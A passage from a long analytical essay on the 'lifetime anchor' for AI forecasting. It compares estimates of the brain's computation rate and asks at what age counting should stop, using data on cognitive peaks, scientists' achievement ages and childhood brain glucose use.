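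Drexler's argument can hold even if those guesses are far off. If the brain's capacity were 10^15 FLOP/s, transcribing speech would need only a millionth of it, the equivalent of 86,000 neurons. At 10^18 FLOP/s, it would need the equivalent of 86 neurons. He considered it implausible that such substantial tasks would all use so little of the brain.

The main weakness of this comparison is that the machines may not have done the same jobs as the brain. Deep Speech 2 turned sound into text, but a person who listens to a sentence also understands it. Drexler acknowledged this for translation, where he counted vocabulary, grammar and idiom but left out broader understanding. He and Carlsmith disagree about images mostly for the same reason. Both start from 10^10 FLOP/s and put the share of the brain at around a thousandth, but only Carlsmith multiplies by 100 to account for what the machine can't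 do. The comparison is therefore strong evidence against 10^18 FLOP/s and much weaker evidence against 10^15.

All these functional estimates also leave out learning, because they count the FLOP used by networks that had already finished training. If learning in the brain takes about as much extra computation as gradient descent, including it would raise the estimates by only a factor of about two.

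### The limit set by energy

Landauer's principle, which the physicist Rolf Landauer published in 1961, gives the least energy a computer must release as heat when it erases information. A memory cell that might hold either a 0 or a 1 has two possible states. After erasure it has only one, so its entropy, a measure of how many arrangements are possible, has fallen. The second law of thermodynamics does not allow total entropy to fall, so the surroundings must gain at least as much entropy as the cell lost. They gain it by absorbing heat. The minimum energy per erased bit is

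E = k × T × ln 2,

where k is Boltzmann's constant, 1.38 × 10^-23 joules per kelvin, T is the absolute temperature of the surroundings, and ln 2 is about 0.693.

The brain operates at about 310 kelvin, or 37 °C, so

E = 1.38 × 10^-23 × 310 × 0.693 ≈ 3 × 10^-21 joules.

Most estimates of the brain's power use are between 10 and 20 watts. At 20 watts, or 20 joules per second, the brain can erase at most

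20 ÷ (3 × 10^-21) ≈ 7 × 10^21 bits per second.

This limit is generous. Loose estimates suggest that about 40 percent of the brain's energy keeps its cells alive and in repair. Subtracting that share lowers the limit to about 4 × 10^21, a small change at this scale.

The limit on FLOP/s depends on how many bits each FLOP erases. An ordinary FLOP starts with two numbers of n bits each and ends with one, so a computer that doesn't save the inputs loses at least n bits. With 8-bit numbers, 7 × 10^21 erasures per second allow at most about 9 × 10^20 FLOP/s. Real digital circuits also erase bits at intermediate steps. Carlsmith cites an estimate that an efficient multiplier erases 8n² bits, or 512 for 8-bit numbers, which reduces the limit to about 10^19 FLOP/s. The highest figure, 7 × 10^21 FLOP/s, assumes that each FLOP erases a single bit.

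All of this limits a conventional computer running on the brain's power supply. To make it a limit on what a computer needs to match the brain, one must also assume that

FLOP/s needed to match the brain ≤ bits the brain erases per second.

Under Landauer's principle, a computation that loses no information has no minimum energy requirement, however long it is. For example, splitting a number into its two prime factors need not lose information, because the number and its factors determine each other, yet an ordinary computer needs many FLOP to find them. If the brain did much of its work reversibly, a conventional computer might need more FLOP/s to match it than the Landauer limit allows.

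Most of the experts Carlsmith consulted on this method thought the brain erases far more bits than the number of FLOP a computer would need to match it. Michael Frank, a specialist in reversible computing, was less sure and thought some processes in the brain might be close to reversible. The brain's energy use per signal seems too high for a nearly reversible system, which supports the majority view. If about 10^14 spikes arrive at synapses each second, 20 watts provides 2 × 10^-13 joules for each, or about 70 million times Landauer's minimum for erasing one bit.

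The limit is loose, since the same figure would allow 70 million FLOP per arriving spike. Carlsmith thinks it is less than 10 percent likely that matching the brain takes more than 10^21 FLOP/s.

### Signal traffic in brains and computers

Large computers often spend more time moving data than doing arithmetic. The Graph 500 test measures how fast a computer moves data by having it explore a huge random network of points, following the links, or edges, between them. The score is in traversed edges per second (TEPS).

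A brain can't take the test, but one can treat its neurons as points, its synapses as edges, and each spike that reaches a synapse as one traversal. AI Impacts' *Brain performance in TEPS*, first published in 2015, uses this approach:

1.8 to 3.2 × 10^14 synapses × 0.1 to 2 spikes per second = 0.18 to 6.4 × 10^14 TEPS.

In 2014, the supercomputer Sequoia at Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory in California held the record, at 2.3 × 10^13. By this measure, it was already within the very bottom of the brain's range.

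To convert TEPS into FLOP/s, AI Impacts compared eight supercomputers and found a median of 1.9 billion TEPS for every 10^12 FLOP/s. If the human brain had the same ratio, it would perform 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 FLOP/s.

AI Impacts had not investigated whether the balance is similar, and there is little reason to expect it. The ratio is about 500 FLOP per edge, five times Carlsmith's high figure for transmitting a spike. It reflects supercomputer designs from a decade ago, which did a lot of arithmetic for each piece of data moved. The networks also differ, since a point in the test has 32 links on average and a neuron has several thousand.

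Nor is the estimate independent of the one from synapses and spikes, because it multiplies nearly the same two numbers.

### Emulating a brain and matching its abilities

The highest published figures come from people with a more demanding goal. In 2008 Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom, both at the Future of Humanity Institute, studied whole brain emulation, which means copying a brain into software in enough detail that the copy behaves as the original would. AI Impacts lists their estimates for the three levels of detail that participants at their workshop considered most plausible:

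- 10^18 FLOPS for a network of spiking neurons, with the changing state of every connection.
- 10^22 for electrophysiology, which adds the voltages, currents and ion channels in each small compartment of each cell.
- 10^25 for the metabolome, which adds the concentrations of about 100 chemicals in each compartment.

The middle estimate, 10^22 FLOP/s, assumes 10^15 compartments, each needing 1,000 FLOP per time step, with 10,000 time steps a second. The lowest estimate is published as 10^18 FLOP/s, but its inputs of 10^15 connections, 10 FLOP per connection per time step and 1,000 time steps a second multiply to 10^19 FLOP/s, ten times as much.

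Sandberg and Bostrom also considered a coarser model that keeps only the average activity of groups of neurons. It has 10^13 connections and updates each 100 times a second, so it needs 10^15 FLOP/s, the same as the standard brain rate. Two workshop participants were more optimistic about such high-level models than the rest. Some evidence supports these models, since about ten variables can capture most of the activity in local networks of thousands of neurons. Carlsmith put this kind of simplification at the top of his list for further study.

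The computation needed to imitate a computer chip depends heavily on whether the goal is to simulate its parts or only to reproduce its results. The 6502, an old processor, ran at about a million cycles a second. One group of programmers simulated it transistor by transistor on a computer running at about a billion cycles a second, but the simulation completed only about 1,000 cycles a second. Each simulated cycle therefore took about a million cycles of the newer computer. The newer computer could have done the same calculations directly, and much faster than the 6502 did.

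Carlsmith estimates the computation a machine needs to match the brain's performance on tasks. Open Philanthropy's summary of his work notes that the machine need not work internally like the brain. An emulation does have to reproduce the brain's internal workings, because its designers want it to behave like the original without having to understand how the brain produces that behaviour.

The 10^25 figure is more than 1,000 times the energy limit, but it breaks no law of physics, because a simulation has to calculate every step of how a cell's molecules move and react, and the cell itself does not. The highest estimate AI Impacts lists, 10^28, treats the proteins in a cell's internal scaffolding as bits that switch every nanosecond. AI Impacts has not reviewed the older estimates and says some of them do not look credible.

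### Comparing the methods

The brain totals below are the FLOP/s figures multiplied by 10^9 seconds.

| Method | FLOP/s | What it can show | Brain total, FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synapses and spikes (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 10^17 | Enough, if simple neuron models suffice | 10^22 to 10^26 |
| Retina, edges and motion (Moravec) | 10^12 to 10^15 | Enough, if the retina is typical and does little else | 10^21 to 10^24 |
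| Retina, predicting spikes | 10^16 to 10^20 | Probably too much | 10^25 to 10^29 |
| Visual cortex (Carlsmith) | 10^13 to 3 × 10^17 | Enough, if the guessed share and allowance are right | 10^22 to 3 × 10^26 |
| Speech, images and translation (Drexler) | 10^12 to 10^13, and below 10^15 | Enough, if the machines did the same jobs | 10^21 to 10^22, and below 10^24 |
| Energy limit | 10^19 to 7 × 10^21 | A ceiling, if the brain erases at least a bit per FLOP needed | 10^28 to 7 × 10^30 |
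| Communication (AI Impacts) | 9 × 10^15 to 3.4 × 10^17 | Enough, if brains are balanced like supercomputers | 9 × 10^24 to 3.4 × 10^26 |
| Emulation (Sandberg and Bostrom) | 10^18, 10^22 or 10^25 | Too much for matching abilities | 10^27, 10^31 or 10^34 |

The standard estimate of 10^15 FLOP per second falls within the ranges from synapse counts and the visual cortex, and at the top of Moravec's range. This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because Carlsmith calls his own inputs for the visual cortex "very made-up". The range based on communication starts at about ten times the standard figure, but it is higher because it uses a ratio that describes supercomputers.

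Drexler's lowest figure and the highest from the retina differ by eight orders of magnitude, even though both come from networks doing perceptual work. Predicting the spikes of 2,500 ganglion cells responding to a 50 by 50 pixel image takes about 2 × 10^10 FLOP/s. Recognising ten full-colour photographs a second, each with about 20 times as many pixels, takes half as much. Reproducing what the cells do can evidently require much more computation than performing a useful visual task.

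The lifetime anchor concerns a machine that can do a person's work, so estimates based on useful output are more relevant. They support a figure of 10^15 FLOP/s or less, provided the allowance for learning and missing abilities is no more than about a hundredfold.

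## Choosing the age at which counting stops

Estimates of development time can't differ by several orders of magnitude, as estimates of the brain's computation rate do, because even the longest human lives last less than four billion seconds. Choosing a number within that limit requires deciding what the machine has to be able to do, since people learn to talk, do algebra and run a laboratory at very different ages.

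Cotra doesn't base her estimate that people take a billion seconds to reach peak productivity on data about careers or test scores. Peak productivity is also a demanding standard, because people can do most jobs well some years before their peak, and her forecast doesn't require a model to be quite as capable as a human.

The starting point matters much less than the stopping age, because counting from conception instead of birth barely changes a total that runs to age 32. The extra nine months would add 37 percent to a count that stopped at age two, but an embryo starts with no neurons, so 10^15 FLOP/s is far too high for the early part of pregnancy.

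### How the total changes with age

The table below uses 10^15 FLOP/s at every age and includes sleep, although brain activity and waking hours both change as children grow.

| Age | Calendar seconds | Brain total, FLOP | Share of 10^24 | Rough milestone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.3 × 10^7 | 6.3 × 10^22 | 6% | Short phrases |
| 5 | 1.6 × 10^8 | 1.6 × 10^23 | 16% | Fluent speech |
| 12 | 3.8 × 10^8 | 3.8 × 10^23 | 38% | End of primary school |
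| 15 | 4.7 × 10^8 | 4.7 × 10^23 | 47% | End of lower secondary school |
| 18 | 5.7 × 10^8 | 5.7 × 10^23 | 57% | Legal adulthood in most countries |
| 25 | 7.9 × 10^8 | 7.9 × 10^23 | 79% | End of a long university course |
| 31.7 | 1.0 × 10^9 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 100% | Peak productivity, as Cotra supposes |

Stopping at 15 instead of 32 lowers the total by a factor of 2.1, and stopping at 2 lowers it about sixteenfold. Counting to age 60 gives 1.9 × 10^24 FLOP. Every stopping age from 15 to 60 therefore gives a total within about a factor of two of the standard total, while Carlsmith's range for the brain's computation rate covers a factor of 10,000.

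Lowering the total by a factor of ten would mean stopping the count just after a child's third birthday. A three-year-old can't do a paid job, so anyone who wants a much smaller number has to argue that most of what happens after that age is unnecessary or that a machine could get through it much faster.

### The case for 15

Steven Byrnes, who also argues for a low estimate of the brain's computation rate, calls 30 years "way overkill" in *Brain-inspired AGI and the "lifetime anchor"* (2021). He points out that the smartest 15-year-olds are much better programmers than most adults, and even they didn't spend every minute learning as efficiently as possible. He expects that correcting for this would lower the lifetime estimate by less than one order of magnitude.

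Byrnes raises the point while estimating how long a training run would take. DeepMind trained AlphaStar in 14 days with about 10^23 FLOP, so 10^24 FLOP at the same pace would take 140 days. Stopping the count at age 15 would shorten that to 66 days.

Programming better than most adults doesn't take much skill, because most adults have never learned to program. A comparison with professional programmers would be more informative, but Byrnes doesn't make one. Programming is also unusually accessible to young people. A teenager can practise it alone on a cheap computer and find out within seconds whether a program works, which isn't possible with surgery or management.

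Still, his argument doesn't require many such teenagers. Cotra's forecast concerns a single trained model that people then copy, so one person who is good enough by 15 would show that 15 years can be enough, at least for a learner that gifted. Programming at that level might still not be enough to transform the economy.

### Time spent learning other things

The second half of Byrnes's argument, about inefficient learning, could matter more than the choice of age. Davidson and Houlden estimate the size of this inefficiency in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* (2025), a study from the research organisation Forethought. They take the standard 10^24 FLOP for a human lifetime of learning and ask how much of it helps a machine learning expert do AI research. An expert spends at most eight hours a day on focused, relevant learning, and plausibly much less after excluding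 school subjects such as poetry and history. Davidson and Houlden conclude that irrelevant time inflates the total by a factor of at least 3 to 10.

Dividing 10^24 by those factors leaves between 1 × 10^23 and 3.3 × 10^23 FLOP. The factor of three is 24 hours divided by eight, so it already excludes sleep, and removing sleep separately would subtract it twice. Multiplying this reduction by the one from stopping at 15 would also be a mistake, because researchers do much of their focused study after that age, and Davidson and Houlden want to keep those hours.

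School timetables also suggest that formal study takes up little of childhood. Pupils in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, receive an average of 7,634 hours of compulsory teaching in primary and lower secondary school, according to the OECD's *How much time do students spend in the classroom*. The figure ranges from 5,245 hours in Poland to 11,000 in Australia. The average equals 318 24-hour days, or less than 6 percent of the time from birth to age 15. At 10^15 FLOP/s, the brain would perform 2.7 × 10^22 FLOP in that time. Reading, writing, literature and mathematics take up 41 percent of the compulsory hours in primary school and 27 percent in lower secondary school.

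These hours understate deliberate study, because they leave out homework and, according to a newer edition of the OECD figures, extracurricular activities and exam periods. A bigger problem with counting only focused study is that lessons work only because pupils can already see, talk and follow what other people mean. They learned those things at home and at play, in hours that such a count excludes.

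### How much people learn in the early years

Forethought's research note *How Far Can AI Progress Before Hitting Effective Physical Limits* (2025) argues that human learning leaves a lot of room for improvement, partly because people spend so little of their time on focused academic learning. In an online discussion of the note that year, one critic replied that children spend at least a tenth of their first decade building a world model, meaning a general understanding of how things and people behave. The critic said that evolution has heavily optimised at least the first couple of years of this, so much better schooling would hardly reduce the total amount of learning a person needs. The critic also guessed that more of the valuable learning happens in the first two years than others in the discussion believed.

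Another participant disagreed and said the valuable period runs from birth to age 25, or more specifically from 2 to 7 and then from 13 to 25. Those two spans add up to 17 years, or 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP, which is close to the total for stopping at 18.

The critic's view does not imply that a machine could stop at the level of a two-year-old. It implies that the early years are hard to shorten and the later ones may not be. Suppose a machine needed the full 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP for the first two years but could learn everything after that with a tenth of the computation. The total would be

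6.3 × 10^22 + 0.1 × 9.4 × 10^23 ≈ 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP.

If later learning took only a hundredth of the computation, the total would be 7.2 × 10^22 FLOP. The total could not fall below the 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP of the first two years, however efficient later learning became. On this view, the top row of the table is a lower limit for a machine that learns the way people do.

Neither side offered measurements of how much children learn at each age. The critic cited similarities between young children and chimpanzees, described in Joseph Henrich's *The Secret of Our Success*, as a sign that evolution fixed how the first year or two of learning works long ago. The other participant objected that the underlying study compared carefully selected chimpanzees with fairly average humans. If the similarities are real, they also count against stopping at two, because most of what makes an adult human more useful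 than a chimpanzee would have to develop after that age.

### When mental abilities peak

Psychologists have better data on when people do best on mental tests. In *When Does Cognitive Functioning Peak?* (2015), Joshua Hartshorne and Laura Germine reanalysed the scores of 2,450 people aged 16 to 89 who had taken the Wechsler intelligence and memory tests, mostly in the 1990s. The age at which scores peaked differed widely from one test to another. Hartshorne and Germine then checked this pattern on 48,537 volunteers who took short tests online.

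In the online tests described in MIT News' *The rise and fall of cognitive skills*, information-processing speed peaked at 18 or 19. Short-term memory improved until about 25, levelled off and began to decline at around 35. People were best at judging others' emotions in their 40s or 50s, and their vocabulary peaked in their late 60s or early 70s. The estimate is about 6 × 10^23 FLOP if counting stops at the first of these peaks and about 2.2 × 10^24 if it stops at the last.

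Both sets of data compare people of different ages at one time, so differences between generations can look like effects of age. In the older Wechsler data, for example, vocabulary peaked mostly in the 40s, more than 20 years earlier than online. Hartshorne and Germine checked the General Social Survey, which has tested Americans' vocabulary for decades, and found that more recent generations do peak later (Association for Psychological Science, *The Cognitive Upside of Aging*). But *Cognitive Aging Revisited* (2025) reports that verbal comprehension on the newest Wechsler test is highest at 45 to 54, again earlier than online. This gap may arise because verbal comprehension is broader than vocabulary, or because people who volunteer for online word quizzes are unusual.

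Following the same people over time reduces this problem. *Longitudinal Modeling of Age-Dependent Latent Traits* (2023) does this and estimates that executive function (the ability to plan, switch between tasks and resist impulses) peaks at 22, memory for events at 28 and working memory at 34. The estimate for event memory is the least certain, because many people scored close to the maximum and the test could not distinguish the best from the very good.

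For the lifetime anchor, the age at which people nearly reach their peak matters more than the age of the peak itself. *A canonical trajectory of executive function maturation from adolescence to adulthood* (Tervo-Clemmens, Calabro and colleagues, 2023) combined four datasets covering 10,766 people aged 8 to 35 and 23 measures of executive function. Twenty of the measures changed clearly with age, and nearly all of those followed the same curve. Performance improved quickly between 10 and 15 and more slowly until 18, then settled at adult levels between 18 and 20.

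The two ages are far apart for sustained attention. Francesca Fortenbaugh and colleagues asked 10,430 people to watch city and mountain scenes fade into one another for four minutes and press a key only for the cities. Scores peaked at about 43, but people made very large gains between 10 and 16 and much smaller ones afterwards, the Association for Psychological Science reports. Counting to 43 instead of 16 would include those smaller gains but add 27 years of computation, or 8.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

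These results partly support Byrnes, since general mental abilities are close to adult levels well before 32. But the tests were designed not to require specialist training, so they can show that an 18-year-old is ready to learn engineering without showing that they can already build a bridge.

The age at which test scores peak also depends on both learning and ageing. Scores stop rising once ageing takes away as much as learning adds, even if people are still learning. A peak in processing speed at 18 is therefore no evidence that learning is complete by then, which matters for a machine because it need not age.

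The age at which people perform best also varies with education. In *Does higher education hone cognitive functioning and learning efficacy*, people whose highest qualification was from high school performed best at 17, and those with bachelor's degrees at 22. Both ages are within a year of typical graduation, so mental performance may be highest while people are still studying. Alternatively, the older high-school group may have lost many of its strongest students to university, since a 17-year-old with a high-school diploma may soon go on to a degree, while a 30-year-old with the same diploma probably won't.

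The highest proposed peak age, 55 to 60, comes from a weighted index that includes personality as well as cognitive abilities. *Worried about turning 60* (Gignac, 2025) describes the index, which Gignac and a colleague built from existing large studies. Its 16 traits include reasoning, memory and knowledge, but also conscientiousness, which peaks at around 65, and emotional stability, which peaks at around 75. The result depends on which traits are included and how they are weighted, and an AI model probably wouldn't need 75 years of experience to become emotionally stable. Even so, counting to 60 would give slightly less than twice the standard total.

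### When scientists and inventors do their best work

Records of achievement come closer to Cotra's criterion than test scores do, because they measure what people produce. *Age and Great Invention* (Jones, 2008) gives the ages at which 547 Nobel Prize winners did their prize-winning research and 286 inventors made notable technical advances. They were in their 30s for 42 percent of these achievements, in their 40s for 30 percent and past 50 for about 14 percent. Only 7 percent came at or before age 26, and none before 19.

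More recent figures are similar. *A dataset of publication records for Nobel laureates* reports that laureates produced their prize-winning papers at an average age of 37.9 in physics, 41.0 in chemistry and 41.6 in medicine. Counting computation up to age 40 gives 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP.

These ages are upper limits on when the scientists had learned enough to make their discoveries, because research takes years and can also be delayed by a lack of funding, equipment or luck. The samples also include only extraordinary people, and nobody knows whether transforming the economy would take discoveries like theirs or only a very large amount of competent work.

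Jones tried to separate the age at which people become able to make discoveries from the age at which they happen to make them. He also had to allow for the fact that a country with many 50-year-old scientists will produce many discoveries by 50-year-olds. His model is

share of achievements at age a = (people of age a × their average potential) ÷ (the same product added up over all ages).

He took the number of Americans of each age from census records and estimated potential from the achievements of American innovators. Innovators began their active careers at an average age of about 23 in 1900 and about 31 in 2000. The age at which they were most likely to make a great discovery rose from about 30 to nearly 40.

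The career-start age for 2000 almost matches Cotra's 32, so her assumption is reasonable for a machine that has to do leading research. But counting to the start of an innovator's career gives 7.3 × 10^23 FLOP for 1900 and 9.8 × 10^23 for 2000, even though human brains can't have changed much in a century. Jones attributes the later start largely to longer training, as each generation has more existing knowledge to master before it can add anything.

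Two pieces of evidence support him. Future laureates who were between their first and final degrees when a world war broke out finished their doctorates about two years later than others, so they had to make up the lost training and could not replace it just by growing older. The war years added about 6 × 10^22 FLOP to each student's brain total, with little of the training they needed. The second piece of evidence is from physics, where the age at which physicists did their great work fell in the early 20th century. It was lowest in the late 1920s, when quantum mechanics had replaced much of the older theory and newcomers had less to learn before they reached the frontier, and it has risen since.

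## How the brain's activity changes during childhood

The standard calculation uses one rate, 10^15 FLOP/s, for every second from birth to age 32. Carlsmith based that rate mostly on adult brains, but a child's brain differs from an adult's in its size, its number of synapses and the amount of fuel it uses. A more careful calculation lets the rate R vary with age a and adds up the computation over each short stretch of time:

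brain total = ∫ R(a) da, from birth to the stopping age.

If R is constant, the integral is R multiplied by the time, which is Cotra's product. Nobody has measured R directly at any age, but physiologists have measured synapses and fuel use in children, and their measurements give a rough idea of how R might rise and fall.

### Synapses gained and lost

The brain makes more synapses than it keeps. For *Synaptic density in human frontal cortex* (1979), Peter Huttenlocher of the University of Chicago counted synapses in one layer of one fold of the frontal lobe in 21 human brains, from newborns to people aged 90. Between the ages of 16 and 72, people had about 1.1 billion synapses per cubic millimetre. Newborns already had a similar density, though their synapses looked immature. Density peaked at age one to two, about 50 percent above the adult average, and fell between 2 and 16, a loss neuroscientists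 call pruning.

The estimated timing of the fall is based on very little data. According to *Rethinking schizophrenia in the context of normal neurodevelopment*, Huttenlocher's sample included only one brain from between the ages of 7 and 25, and one from between 25 and 50.

Huttenlocher and Arun Dabholkar later compared several parts of the cortex and found that they change at different ages, as UChicago Medicine's *Connections in brain provide clues to learning* (1997) describes. Studies of macaque monkeys, however, had suggested that all areas peak together, at about three and a half months. *Pyramidal cell development* notes that the two sets of studies examined different species, and that neither corrected its counts for the growth of the cortex.

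More recent summaries give a later peak for human synapse density and a longer period of pruning. Bianchi, Stimpson and colleagues (2014), in *Synaptogenesis and Development of Pyramidal Neuron Dendritic Morphology in the Chimpanzee Neocortex*, place the peak at around age five and say pruning continues into the twenties. *The synaptic hypothesis of schizophrenia version III* gives a fall in density of about 40 percent from childhood through adolescence, which would make the peak about 1.7 times the adult level.

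The number of synapses depends on the brain's size as well as their density. By common textbook figures, a newborn's brain weighs about 27 percent as much as an adult's, and a two-year-old's about 80 percent. If synapse numbers scale with weight, a newborn with adult density has about a quarter of the adult number. At 18 months, the brain is roughly two-thirds of its adult weight and has 50 percent more synapses per cubic millimetre than an adult's, so the total is about the same. The total can therefore keep rising for some years after density stops rising. These estimates are rough because Huttenlocher's density figures come from one small part of the cortex.

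### Fuel use from birth to adulthood

The brain runs mainly on glucose. To measure how fast it uses glucose, researchers inject a slightly radioactive substitute that cells absorb but can't fully break down, then use a PET (positron emission tomography) scanner to detect where it collects. In the 1980s, the neurologist Harry Chugani and colleagues used this method on 29 children and seven young adults. Science News' *A hungry brain slurps up a kid's energy* explains that using radiation on healthy children purely for research would be unethical, so the children were patients with a suspected brain disorder who later turned out to be healthy.

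*Trajectories of Brain Lactate and Re-visited Oxygen-Glucose Index Calculations Do Not Support* (Benveniste, Dienel and colleagues, 2018) reports how fast the brain uses glucose at different ages. In the first year, a gram of brain used 0.204 micromoles of glucose a minute, compared with 0.243 in adults. The rate was 0.481 between ages 3 and 8, about twice the adult rate, and 0.392 between 9 and 15. The group aged 1 to 2 contained only four children.

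According to a later review of the PET work, *A critical period of brain development* (1998), glucose use in the cortex rises until about age four, stays very high until 10 and falls to adult levels at 16 to 18. The timing varies by region. Newborns use the most glucose in regions such as the primary sensory and motor cortex and the brain stem, while use in the frontal cortex increases between 6 and 12 months.

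For the lifetime estimate, the whole brain's glucose use matters more than the rate per gram. Christopher Kuzawa, an anthropologist at Northwestern University, and his colleagues calculated the whole brain's use by combining PET data from 36 people with brain volumes from 402, as reported in Kazinform's *Energy-hungry brain likely cause for slow human growth* (2014). They found that it peaks at about age five, at twice the adult level. In their paper, *Metabolic costs and evolutionary implications of human brain development* (2014), they estimated that the brain's share peaks at 66 percent of the energy the body uses at rest and 43 percent of its daily energy needs. Chugani was a co-author, and the 36 people match his 29 children and seven adults, so the study isn't an independent check on his rates per gram.

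Blood flow provides a partly independent check on the glucose estimates. *Why do humans undergo an adiposity rebound?* (Aronoff, Ragin and colleagues, 2022) used magnetic resonance imaging to measure blood flow to the brain in 82 people aged 0 to 60. Flow peaked at 5.6 years, close to the 5.2 years that Kuzawa's team found for glucose. Converting blood flow to glucose gave a peak of 143 grams a day, compared with Kuzawa's 146 for girls and 167 for boys. The agreement on timing is more convincing than the agreement on size, because the size depends on a conversion factor from a 1980 study and ultrasound studies show a much smaller rise in blood flow during childhood.

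Other scans also give different sizes for the peak. *Imaging insights of FDG-PET from neonates to infants* reports a peak only about 30 percent above the adult level, at around age four.

### Firing rates in infants and children

Spike rates would be a more direct guide to computation than glucose use, but there seem to be no published average rates for healthy children. Boston Children's Hospital now records single neurons in children who have electrodes in their brains to monitor epilepsy. These recordings could eventually help, though they would cover only children with a brain disorder and only the places where doctors needed electrodes.

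Neurons fire less in young rodents than in adults. *Uncorrelated Neural Firing in Mouse Visual Cortex during Spontaneous Retinal Waves* describes low spike rates in the cortex of newborn mice, with bursts of activity between long silences. *Slow-Wave Activity in the S1HL Cortex Is Contributed by Different Layer-Specific Field Potential Sources during Development* reports that rats about two weeks old have less spiking than adults in every layer of the cortex.

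The human evidence comes from slices of surgically removed brain tissue. Barzó, Szöts and colleagues (2025), in *Electrophysiology and Morphology of Human Cortical Supragranular Pyramidal Cells in a Wide Age Range*, studied cells from people of all ages up to 85 and found that pyramidal cells become less excitable during the first year. Excitability is how readily a cell responds to a given input. How much a neuron fires also depends on how much input it receives in the living brain, which researchers can't measure in a slice, so the finding doesn't establish that babies' neurons fire more than adults' do. An older study of slices from children with epilepsy, *Neurophysiology of neocortical slices resected from children undergoing surgical treatment for epilepsy*, concluded that communication between neurons is qualitatively mature within the first year.

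If babies resemble young rodents in this respect, the standard calculation overstates how much the brain computes in the first months of life. None of this evidence gives a firing rate at age five, when the brain uses the most glucose.

### Working out the integral

Glucose use is the only one of these measurements that covers the whole of childhood in absolute units, so the calculation below uses it as a stand-in for the rate of computation:

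R(a) = 10^15 FLOP/s × (glucose per gram at age a ÷ adult glucose per gram) × (brain weight at age a ÷ adult brain weight).

Chugani's age groups leave gaps at ages 2 to 3 and 16 to 18, and the table fills each with the average of the groups on either side. It also assumes that brain weight rises in a straight line from 27 percent of the adult figure at birth to 80 percent at age two, and then to 100 percent at six, when the brain reaches roughly adult size. Chugani's rates are for the cerebral hemispheres, but the calculation applies them to the whole brain.

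| Age | Glucose per gram (adult = 1) | Brain weight (adult = 1) | Rate, FLOP/s | Computation, in units of 10^22 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 to 1 | 0.84 | 0.40 | 3.4 × 10^14 | 1.1 |
| 1 to 2 | 1.13 | 0.67 | 7.5 × 10^14 | 2.4 |
| 2 to 3 | 1.55 | 0.83 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 4.0 |
| 3 to 9 | 1.98 | 0.96 | 1.9 × 10^15 | 36.1 |
| 9 to 16 | 1.61 | 1 | 1.6 × 10^15 | 35.6 |
| 16 to 18 | 1.31 | 1 | 1.3 × 10^15 | 8.2 |
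| 18 to 31.7 | 1 | 1 | 1.0 × 10^15 | 43.2 |

The total up to age 18 is 8.7 × 10^23 FLOP, 54 percent more than the 5.7 × 10^23 that a constant rate gives. Up to age 31.7, it is 1.3 × 10^24 FLOP, 31 percent more than the constant-rate total of 1.0 × 10^24. The first two years contribute less than they would at a constant rate, but the years from 3 to 16 more than make up for it.

Using synapse density instead of glucose gives a similar answer. If the brain ran at 1.7 times the adult rate from birth to age 18, matching the highest estimate of peak synapse density, the totals would be only about 9.5 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18 and 1.4 × 10^24 by age 31.7. The assumed rate is too high, since newborns start with far fewer synapses and the peak doesn't last for 18 years.

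### Why glucose may overstate the computation

Children's brains may not burn all the glucose that the PET scans imply. Fully burning a glucose molecule takes six oxygen molecules and yields far more usable energy than breaking it down without oxygen. But children's oxygen use exceeds the adult level by much less than their glucose use does. In one comparison that Benveniste and colleagues cite, nine children aged 3 to 11 used 2.31 micromoles of oxygen per gram of brain per minute, only 24 percent more than the 1.86 used by 12 adults. If the brain's rate of computation is also 24 percent higher from ages 3 to 18, and at the adult level at all other ages, the total is 6.8 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18 and 1.1 × 10^24 by age 31.7.

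It isn't clear where the remaining glucose would go. Benveniste and colleagues measured lactate in the brains of 65 children aged 2 to 7 and found much less than there would be if the brain were turning this glucose into lactate and releasing it into the blood. The brain also can't be turning all of it into new tissue, because they calculate that this would add about 1,800 grams a month to a brain of 1,300 grams.

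The PET figures may be inaccurate. PET measures glucose use with a radioactive substitute that doesn't enter cells and react at quite the same speed as real glucose, so researchers correct for the difference with a conversion factor. Chugani used 0.42 at all ages, while later studies of adults found values of 0.65 to 0.85. The error would affect the integral only if the true factor changes as children grow, because the integral uses the ratio of children's glucose use to adults', and a constant error cancels out. Nobody has established whether the factor changes with age.

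Even accurate glucose figures wouldn't measure computation, because the brain also uses energy for growth and maintenance. *Impact of glucose metabolism on the developing brain* estimates that about 70 percent of the energy from glucose is used for signalling. If that share were the same at every age, it would cancel out of the ratio. But a child's brain is building synapses and adding myelin, the fatty insulation around axons, so the share for signalling may well be lower. In the extreme case, all the glucose above the adult level is used for construction, and the child's rate never exceeds 10^15 FLOP/s. The totals then fall to 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP by age 18 and 9.7 × 10^23 by age 31.7, slightly below the constant-rate figures because the brain is smaller in infancy.

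Counting the activity of synapses that are about to be pruned may inflate the total, because they may contribute little to what the child can do. This is a good objection to an estimate of the computation a five-year-old needs for everyday activities, but a weaker one to an estimate of the computation needed for learning. *Development of prefrontal cortex* describes pruning as a way of tuning connections through experience, by selecting from a larger number. If the brain learns partly by trying out many connections and keeping the useful ones, then testing the discarded ones was part of learning, and a machine that learned in the same way would also need computation to test connections it later discarded.

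### Whether the correction changes the order of magnitude

The brain's higher activity in childhood does not raise the total from 10^24 to 10^25 FLOP. To reach 10^25 FLOP by age 31.7, the brain would have to average about 17 times the adult rate throughout the first 18 years. A young child's brain uses glucose at twice the adult level, which already takes 66 percent of the energy the body uses at rest. Seventeen times the adult level would take more than five times the resting energy of the whole body. A child's brain could reach that rate only by doing far more computation per unit of energy than an adult's, and no evidence suggests that it does.

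Even if the brain did no useful computation before age 18, the years from 18 to 31.7 would still contribute 4.3 × 10^23 FLOP, less than a factor of three below the standard total.

The correction matters more when the count stops early. With the glucose figures, the total for the first two years falls from 6.3 × 10^22 to 3.4 × 10^22 FLOP, which roughly halves the lower limit for a machine that must repeat those years. But the total at age 15 rises from 4.7 × 10^23 to 7.4 × 10^23 FLOP. Stopping at 15 instead of 31.7 years then reduces the total by a factor of 1.8, compared with 2.1 at a constant rate.

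## Whether to count sleep

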